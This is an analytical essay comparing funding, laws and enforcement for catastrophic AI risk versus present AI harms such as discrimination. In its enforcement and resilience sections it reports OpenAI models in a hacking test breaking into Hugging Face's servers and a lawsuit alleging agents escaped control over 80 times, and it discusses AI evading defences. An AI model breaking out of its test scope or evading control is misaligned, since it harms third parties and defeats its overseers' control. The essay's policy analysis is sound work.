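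A survey can't show what happens when attention is scarce. Participants could give both kinds of risk a high score, but a legislative committee with ten days of hearings on AI has two fewer days for discrimination if it spends two on extinction. News about extinction might, however, persuade the committee to hold fifteen days. Likewise, a new concern could divide foundations' existing budgets or enlarge them. Reading five headlines once may also have less effect than years of coverage.

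*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes a similar distinction. It accepts the experiments as evidence about individuals but leaves questions about agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

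### What legislators and journalists discuss

*Regulating AI* (2026) offers some evidence about institutions. It compared reports by US state legislative committees with research papers, mostly on how people interact with computers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the relevant papers. The danger of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones came up in 48% of the papers and none of the reports. If fear of such systems had pushed bias off state legislatures' agendas, we would expect at least some of the reports to mention that danger. The study does not cover Congress or other countries, and it treats these frequencies as only a rough guide to attention.

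*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists gave more weight than researchers did to tangible social effects, such as misinformation and economic or environmental damage.

Political attention can also cost very little. Three people at ControlAI, a campaign group, persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. If each of them cost $150,000 a year, the total would be $450,000, or about 0.02% of the $1,852 million that thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. Few grants of that size would attract as much political attention, although public backing is not a vote for a particular bill.

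### Where the main laws stand

Laws are a more concrete sign of effort than speeches, but many of the best-known laws are not yet in force or lack enforcement.

| Law | Main concern | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | Present harms | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Both | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
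| Illinois law on AI in employment | Present harms | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado law on automated decisions | Present harms | Duties begin in January 2027, but a court order has suspended enforcement |
| California rules on automated decisions | Present harms | Begin in January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Begins in January 2027 |

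The EU's high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring and credit. Regulators had planned to rely on technical standards that tell companies how to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The EU responded by delaying the rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the original rules demanded too much and that the EU has delayed them without fixing them.

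Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it before it took effect. The new version requires companies to tell people when software materially influences a decision about matters such as jobs, housing or loans. Someone who gets a bad result can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request a human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Until 2030, a company accused of a violation normally gets 60 days to fix it.

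California's rules start on the same day as Colorado's but cover different companies. California's apply only where software replaces human judgement almost entirely, and they exempt most small firms. Colorado's law also covers software that only assists a human decision, whatever the size of the organisation (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A tally that counted each state as one law would not show this difference.

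California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year. These large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the New York law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

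### Which measure of regulation to use

Different measures of regulatory effort favour different sides.

| Measure | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Side that looks better served |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws and bills | A few | Most | Present harms |
| Highest fine for a first violation | $1 million in New York | $20,000 in Colorado | Catastrophic risk |
| New enforcement staff | A new office in New York | None in Colorado | Catastrophic risk |
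| States in a recent joint action | 15, over an AI break-in | 42, over the sale of private chats | Present harms |

The first row relies on Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes most state AI laws and proposals as aimed at bias, discrimination or consumer decisions. Counting them precisely is hard. AI Law Tracker, a website for businesses, follows 1,288 laws, but its list of key deadlines gave a start date of January 2027 for Colorado's 2024 act, which the state had already replaced.

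Comparing maximum fines can also mislead. If Colorado's courts counted each applicant an employer failed to notify as a separate violation, the maximum fine for 50 applicants would be $1 million.

According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the 42 attorneys general opposed the chatbot company Character.AI's plan to auction the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The other coalition sought answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Signing a joint letter takes a state little work, and a single lawsuit could occupy more lawyers than either letter, so the number of signatures is better evidence of agreement than of effort.

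Lawsuits also show that enforcement may depend little on new laws. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, which OpenAI denied (Fortune, 2026). In July, OpenAI models that were supposed to practise hacking in a test broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, KQED reported. California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The claims described in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) rest on public nuisance and unfair competition law, which are both much older than SB 53. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that the suit singled it out.

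Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over harm to users, including children, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Both states can pay for such cases from their general budgets, as civil-rights agencies do when they enforce older laws. A count of AI statutes would not include either suit.

### How a cheap law can move a lot of money

Colorado set aside $46,190 to implement its new law. The money pays for 40% of a lawyer's post for one year to write the rules. The state budgeted nothing for the year after because it expects existing staff to handle complaints, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026).

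Companies' costs could be far larger than the state's. If 5,000 organisations each spent $20,000 on notices, records and human reviews, the total would be $100 million, more than 2,000 times what the state set aside and as much as Humanity AI's average yearly pledge. Nobody has published a real estimate. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state had not calculated the cost.

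The same law could also compel almost no spending. In April 2026 a federal court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the law until he had finished writing the rules and the court had ruled in a case brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The suspension was still in place in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Cautious companies may comply anyway, while others may wait for the court's decision.

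The EU's rules could involve larger sums. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission puts the extra cost of compliance for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each. If the rules covered 10,000 such systems, companies would spend roughly €240 million to €400 million. The postponement lets them delay much of that spending without reducing any foundation's grants for work on present harms.

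Compliance spending counts as extra effort only if companies would not have spent the money anyway. Many companies already publish a document called a "system card" with each new model. Under the RAISE Act, a developer whose system card includes the required details has met the transparency report requirement. For such a company, this part of the law costs almost nothing and changes little. The law may still be useful if it stops the company from dropping the practice later, but that benefit would not appear in any budget.

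Some of the money will also do little good. A company could spend $20,000 on a notice that applicants never read, or on a reviewer who overturns wrong rejections. Counting both as $20,000 of effort against present harms would repeat the problem with attribution fractions, this time with private budgets.

### Money spent against regulation

A funding total counts a grant to a campaign for regulation in full, even if opponents spend five times as much and defeat the bill. This matters most on issues that get little public attention. Elites and institutions largely decide the outcome on such issues, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). The paper also describes new American super PACs (political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums) formed to help elect legislators who want to avoid regulating AI. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than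 $100 million in commitments.

Economists often model such a contest by setting each side's chance of winning equal to its share of total spending. If a bill's supporters spend A and its opponents spend B, the bill passes with probability A/(A + B). Suppose supporters spend $20 million, the amount Anthropic gave to Public First Action.

| Opponents' spending | Chance that the bill passes | Gain from supporters' next $1 million |
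|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 80% | about 0.8 percentage points |
| $20 million | 50% | about 1.2 points |
| $100 million | 17% | about 0.7 points |
| $200 million | 9% | about 0.4 points |

Supporters have $20 million in every row. Opposition spending always lowers their chance of success, but it makes another dollar of support more valuable until the two sides have equal funding, and less valuable after that. Heavy industry spending alone therefore doesn't show that a donor should give to the other side. The model also leaves out who is asking and how much voters care, both of which affect real campaigns.

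Opposition has weakened laws on both sides of the AI debate. Colorado's new law is narrower than the one it replaced. New York lawmakers cut the RAISE Act's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

Public money can also be spent opposing regulation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Any state that defends its law in court then has to spend money to keep it.

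Industry money is not all on one side. Barmann notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both support a comprehensive AI bill still before Congress. Lobbying for such a bill could count as effort for or against regulation, depending on its final text, because a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws could leave people with less protection than they have now.

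## Which agenda does each camp call underfunded, and do the arguments hold?

People who accept the same spending figures could still hold any of at least five competing conclusions about AI funding, depending on how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much weight they give to rights, and what kind of work they think helps. Claims about gaps within one agenda need the fewest assumptions beyond the spending figures, because testing them doesn't require weighing extinction against discrimination.

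| Conclusion | Measure its supporters use | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms are underfunded | Money for each agenda, and the retreat of public enforcement | Whether the next dollar prevents more harm there |
| Catastrophic risk is underfunded | Money compared with the possible loss, or with the cost of building AI | Whether the work lowers the risk |
| Both are underfunded | Money compared with spending outside AI risk | How to divide money between the two |
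| Catastrophic-risk work is overfunded or misdirected | The weak basis of risk estimates, and the focus on controlling models | Whether other defences would do more per dollar |
| The gap lies inside each agenda | Money by type of work, country or donor | Whether good projects are waiting for it |

### The case for present harms

The gap between individual organisations can be wider than the 18.5 to 1 gap between the agendas. In 2025 the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) received $800,000 for 22 months, or about $436,000 a year, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. Redwood Research's latest grant from Coefficient Giving is about $35 million a year, 80 times as much. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which funds people to start AI safety organisations. Its largest grants can exceed $200 million,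 twice what Humanity AI's members plan to spend in an average year. Manifund notes that Project Tailwind automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Public protection has weakened at the same time. The main US workplace-discrimination agency no longer pursues the kind of case that best fits biased software. In autumn 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. The European AI & Society Fund's *Funders' briefing* says the package reverses protections against high-risk uses of AI. The fund has a stake in this claim because it pools foundations' money for European campaign groups, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules.

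The people affected are also easier to identify than the victims of a disaster that has not happened. A lawyer can interview a rejected job applicant, for example, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) mentions children who turn to chatbots for companionship and young workers who may be losing jobs to AI.

Still, knowing who the victims are does not show that a grant would help them. A lawsuit may fail, or the employer may replace one biased tool with another. Defenders of work on catastrophic risk can also reply that prevention often protects people nobody can name. Making a road safer, for example, saves lives even though nobody can tell which drivers would otherwise have died.

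Humanity AI's founders avoid this problem by comparing their money with the power of AI companies rather than with grants for AI safety. "The stakes are too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies", said John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation. That argument doesn't depend on how much anyone has given to prevent extinction. But $100 million a year will never match the companies' budgets, so the founders need evidence that public pressure, research or lawsuits can change what companies do for a small fraction of that money.

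The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, also wants to shift the debate. Its *A Roadmap for Action* says few people understand that the industry has an incentive to hurt working people. It attributes this partly to the attention paid to existential risk and to narrowly technical accounts of bias. A grant to make a hiring tool more accurate would count towards the present-harms total but do little about the concentration of power that worries AI Now.

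DAIR's research director, Alex Hanna, rejects catastrophic risk as a priority altogether. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) criticises a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held on the existential threat of AI. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour but spent most of the event on losing control of AI. Hanna's rejection of catastrophic risk rests mainly on a judgement about its probability, and funding totals could not change that judgement.

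Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, concede more. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they take long-term risks seriously but say that the movements most concerned with extinction receive "outsized resources". They object to multiplying a small probability by a vast number of future lives, because the result will outweigh any violation of a living person's rights. They also suggest that such violations can weaken democracy and so make it harder for countries to cooperate against existential threats, though they accept that this idea needs empirical research. If they are right, even a donor who cared only about extinction would have a reason to fund some work on rights.

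Part of their criticism does not apply to arguments that rely only on people now alive. Jones's economic model, for example, supports large safety budgets without counting future generations. But these arguments still add up lives and money, so the objection that rights set limits on such sums still applies to them.

Different findings should change the minds of different people in this camp. If Humanity AI found few strong proposals in its $10 million open call, people who cite the funding gap should become less confident that money is what the field lacks. People who think the extinction risk is imaginary would need a better estimate of it. In November 2026 Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to established risk-assessment methods used in other fields. A high estimate produced by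 those methods should persuade anyone who shares her objection.

### The case for catastrophic risk

Supporters of work on catastrophic risk can no longer say that their agenda gets less money than the other one, so they compare its funding with what is at stake. 80,000 Hours guesses that donors had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. If companies spend $500 billion a year building AI, they spend $5 billion in less than four days.

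Coefficient Giving adds that time is short. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity work thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, citing models' rapid progress and AI companies' revenue growth. If that is right, a research group that takes three years to hire staff may start too late to be useful.

But Coefficient Giving calls its own spending figures "a proxy" for the number of good opportunities it finds, not proof of need. Given the shortage of people to judge and start projects, its argument supports training evaluators and founders better than it supports more money of any kind.

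Impatient_Longtermist (2025) makes a bolder claim in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude): spending should be more than a thousand times higher. The post compares the low end of Jones's estimates, about $290 billion a year for the United States, with global spending of just over $100 million in 2024.

That second figure was probably too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training that year. It is also out of date, because thirteen funders expect to give $1,852 million in 2026. If Jones is right, the shortfall is now a factor of about 157, which is still enormous but is just over two orders of magnitude rather than "more than 3 OOMs".

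A commenter on the post found a deeper problem. Jones values an American life at $10 million, while charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, by the commenter's figure. A safety grant that saves an expected life for $1 million would be a bargain for the US government, but a donor could save 200 lives by giving the same money to those charities. The post's author agreed, and replied that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers, who use the $10 million figure.

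Comparing spending with the stakes may show that a government spends too little without showing that a philanthropist should give more. To justify giving more, the philanthropist has to know how much a grant lowers the risk, or value future generations enough to make up for a small effect. Coefficient Giving reports that grant quality held steady as its technical safety budget more than tripled. This is the best evidence so far that good projects remain to be funded, but it does not measure how much the grants lower the risk of catastrophe. If outside experts found that the much larger grants of 2026 had achieved clearly less per dollar than those of 2024, people in this camp should stop treating the small total as a reason to give.

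### The case for both

Both agendas look small beside most things that governments and consumers buy. Rockwell (2023) asked forum readers in *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* when AI safety (AIS) would have enough support to no longer count as neglected. One commenter, Jackson Wagner, suggested the US military or the campaign against climate change as a standard. By that standard, governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars, tens of thousands of people would work on strategy and law, and many more would help because it was their job. Another commenter, Linch, guessed that the world spends tens of billions of dollars a year on reducing climate risk and at least as much on ice cream.

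By this standard the two agendas are hardly rivals, and the world could afford both. An extra $1 billion a year in outside funding would raise the catastrophic-risk total by 54% or multiply the present-harms total by eleven.

Some of the research the two camps want is also compatible. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt the case for focusing on catastrophe, made this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think compromise usually fails in AI regulation because a measure against one danger can increase another. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a dangerous system, but it would give those companies more power over everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for research funding, where "compromise is healthy". A foundation can fund one study of how criminals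 use AI and another of how to control advanced systems without either undermining the other.

The comparison's weakness is that no foundation can redirect what the world spends on ice cream. For many donors, an AI grant would replace a grant to another good cause. The European AI & Society Fund interviewed eleven European foundations for *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) and concluded that it had to overcome a belief that AI funding takes money away from foundations' existing priorities. Some of those priorities, such as migration or minority rights, overlap with work on present harms.

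Public interest in AI has not brought in many new donors for safety. Manifund said in 2026 that the big safety funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been active for a long time. Most of the growth in funding has come from people who were already convinced. The claim that both agendas are underfunded would be strongest if new money came from private consumption or ordinary investments. If it came from malaria nets or refugee aid, anyone making the claim would have to show that the AI grants did more good than the work they replaced.

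Even if the claim is right, a donor with $10 million for AI still has to divide the money between the two agendas. Comparing their funding with spending on defence or ice cream doesn't help the donor do that.

### The case against current work on catastrophe

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a powerful but normal technology, like electricity, and that society will take decades to absorb it. On this view, discrimination, job losses, surveillance and concentrated power matter much more than catastrophe, because these harms arise from people using AI to pursue their own interests. They do not claim that the world is safe. Narayanan concludes that "we have work to do but we're on track" in preparing for catastrophic risk, in slides with the same title as the essay.

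They object that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities in catastrophe estimates, but they also make an argument that would matter even if the risk were high. They distinguish nonproliferation, which tries to stop more people from getting powerful AI, from resilience, which limits the damage that anyone who has it can do. For example, controls on dangerous biological materials can stop a terrorist whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a website, but a ban on releasing certain models helps only until somebody else builds an equally capable one.

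Kapoor and Narayanan developed this argument in the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter in May 2026. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no similar bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. They do accept some milder measures, such as companies voluntarily letting others test a model before its release, which might give defenders time to prepare.

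Narayanan and Kapoor want more money for research on risks, but for funders their argument is more about which research to support than about the total. They think too much existing work studies what models could do and too little studies how attackers actually use them. Some catastrophic-risk funders already pay for resilience. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants, which are separate from its AI budget, rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme supports similar work.

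The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that calling some risks "speculative" does not justify giving them low priority. It also disputes that AI will spread slowly and that controls are enough if the system's own goals are unsafe. The last point matters most for resilience, because better locks on a laboratory protect against a person with a chatbot but may do less against an AI system that can find ways around each new defence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of this problem. They concede that spreading powerful models widely could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

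The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that control can fail in practice. It does not show which kind of work should get additional funding, because either better controls or better-protected servers might have prevented it.

Somebody also has to pay for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan blame a sluggish US government for investing too little in it. A philanthropist cannot secure every hospital and power station in the country, so the realistic choice may be between funding a modest safety laboratory and funding a small share of a very large public task. If attackers gain more from new models than defenders do, even where defences are well funded, supporters of resilience should put more money into controlling the models. If improved defences repeatedly contain misuse and runaway agents at low cost, funders of control research should move some of their money into resilience.

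### Gaps inside each agenda

Some critics think the totals hide the more serious shortages. A chapter called *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* finds that donors worried about extreme risks focus unusually heavily on technical problems, such as explaining how models reach their outputs, and neglect social ones. The imbalance may be smaller at Coefficient Giving than the chapter suggests, because less than half of its 2025 total went to technical research. But much of the rest paid for security and training, so lobbying and public campaigns were not necessarily well funded.

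Some insiders in effective altruism, the movement from which many catastrophic-risk donors come, see a shortage of political money, while people outside it see plenty. Nathalie Maréchal, a policy director at Northeastern University, complained as a guest of Bender and Hanna that effective altruists were pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Both sides could be right, because a lobbying group can be short of money in a year when candidates with similar views receive a lot.

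Müller and Spielkamp argue that a small placement can be a direct channel of influence. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy put an adviser in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's forums on AI policy. But the Senate might have chosen Heinrich anyway, and according to Bender only one of the nine forums dealt entirely with existential risk. To show that policy work is underfunded, its supporters would need to identify decisions it changed and projects that a lack of money stopped.

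Groups in some countries may also be underfunded. The European AI & Society Fund's 2023 review found that groups in Germany had much better access to money than groups in Spain and Poland, which struggled to become known to foundations because they published mostly in local languages. Many of the groups the Fund supported expected to cut or end their AI work if its grants stopped. Those grants were hard to replace with public money. One EU programme had €16 million to divide among five priorities, and some applicants found the paperwork too heavy.

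The amounts have stayed small. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* announces a sum that is about a tenth of what Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year, even if the European funders spend it all in one year. Still, a low total for Poland is weak evidence of how much another dollar would achieve there. A better test would be to give equal grants to similar groups in Warsaw and Berlin and compare what they achieved. If the Polish groups did no better, the case for moving money to them would have to rest on fairness.

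The third gap is in who controls the money. The AI Now Institute takes no corporate funding, and only one of the European fund's grantees reported accepting corporate donations. On the catastrophic-risk side, the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is already 13% of the total expected for 2026. If Anthropic's founders and staff gave another $2 billion a year to AI safety, and other giving stayed the same, donors whose wealth is tied to those two companies would supply 58% of the money. A group that depended on these donors might hesitate to call for slower development or to publish something that would hurt the companies' share prices.

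The research would still have some value. A donor who owns shares can still pay for an honest test, and a group with several funders can survive the loss of one. Critics should worry less if groups that depended on AI wealth kept publishing damaging findings about their donors' companies without losing support. If such groups held back those findings, or lost their grants after publishing them, a dollar from other donors would be worth more than a dollar from AI shareholders.

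Work outside catastrophic risk also depends on a few donors. The European fund's grantees relied heavily on three foundations for their general running costs, and several worried because some foundations were reviewing their priorities. Anyone who thinks Coefficient Giving has too much influence over AI safety should have the same concern about those three foundations.

### Which disputes are about facts, probabilities and values?

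Disagreements about spending are the easiest to resolve. Fuller records from funders would do much to settle the arguments about gaps within each agenda. They would help less with the argument between Hanna and Coefficient Giving, who could agree on where every grant went and still disagree completely about the chance of catastrophe.

Better probability estimates would not end every dispute. Suppose everyone agreed that AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor might still prefer resilience to restrictions, because they and Coefficient Giving also disagree about what works, a factual question that nobody can answer by reading a list of grants. Müller and Spielkamp might still refuse to accept that a 1% risk justifies overriding a living person's rights, which is a disagreement about values.

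Some disagreements arise because people use "neglected" in different senses. In Rockwell's discussion, Wagner pointed out that some people mean that society does far too little about a problem, while others mean that the problem is so short of help that almost anyone should work on it. AI safety could stop being neglected in the second sense long before it does in the first.

### Would each camp accept its own argument in reverse?

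The totals have moved enough since 2023 to provide a partial test.

| Period | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | $200–300 million in 2022, by commenters' estimates | Over $200 million pledged in November 2023, with no period given |
| 2025 | $566 million from thirteen funders | $100 million, as one year of Humanity AI's pledge |
| 2026 | $1,852 million expected from the same funders | $100 million, on the same basis |

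The commenters in Rockwell's discussion counted work inside AI companies and perhaps $100 million from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. One of them expected a much lower total in 2023. In late 2023, a supporter of work on catastrophic risk could therefore have cited the headline figures to say that the two agendas had about equal funding, or even that present harms had more, but the comparison would have been unfair because the pledge might cover many years.

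Funders of work on present harms were already making their case in 2023. In June, the European AI & Society Fund called its field "under-resourced" and complained that large sums of Silicon Valley money were going into effective altruism. In December, the Omidyar Network, a foundation that later joined Humanity AI, announced $30 million to put immediate risks ahead of existential ones. Focus groups it had commissioned wanted racial bias, deepfakes and intellectual property to take priority, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023).

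The other camp has been just as consistent. Wagner thought in 2023 that AI safety needed far more work, and Coefficient Giving still called it underfunded in 2025, after funding for the field had grown substantially. Both camps made the same claim when the two agendas' reported funding was close and when it was far apart, so the funding ratio can't be their main reason for it. They aren't being hypocritical, since a field can need more money at both $200 million and $2 billion, but people who would keep their conclusion at any ratio should not present the ratio as their evidence.

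If the 2026 totals were swapped, with $1,852 million for present harms and $100 million for catastrophic risk, Humanity AI's founders could still make the same argument, because they compare themselves with AI companies. However, they would have to explain why so much money had not been enough. Bender and Hanna would not call catastrophic risk underfunded, since they think there is almost nothing to fund, a position they had already taken in 2023 in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*. Müller and Spielkamp, who do take long-term risks seriously, would have to ask whether resources had become "outsized" on their own side.

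If work on present harms received 18.5 times as much funding as work on catastrophic risk, supporters of catastrophic risk work would almost certainly cite the gap. They cited the absence of other donors when their field was tiny. To be consistent, they have to count the gap against their own field now that it runs the other way. Suppose returns are logarithmic and someone thinks catastrophic risk is ten times as important as present harms, once tractability is included. That person should give the next dollar to present harms at the current totals, but to catastrophic risk if the totals were swapped.

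Linch's 2023 comment is an example of an argument that can pass this test. It compared AI safety with preventing catastrophic pandemics, which received about $1 billion a year, and assumed that AI safety was ten times as important and tractable. Money would then do equal good in either cause once AI safety received $10 billion a year. Even when AI safety received only $1 billion, a moderate personal advantage in pandemic work would be enough reason for some people to choose it.

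AI safety funding has now passed the lower of those marks. On Linch's assumptions, and if the pandemic figure has not changed, the next dollar does about 5.4 times as much good in AI safety as in pandemic prevention, down from 33 times when AI safety received $300 million. A donor may reject the assumption of ten, but anyone who accepts it knows in advance how much funding growth should change their mind.
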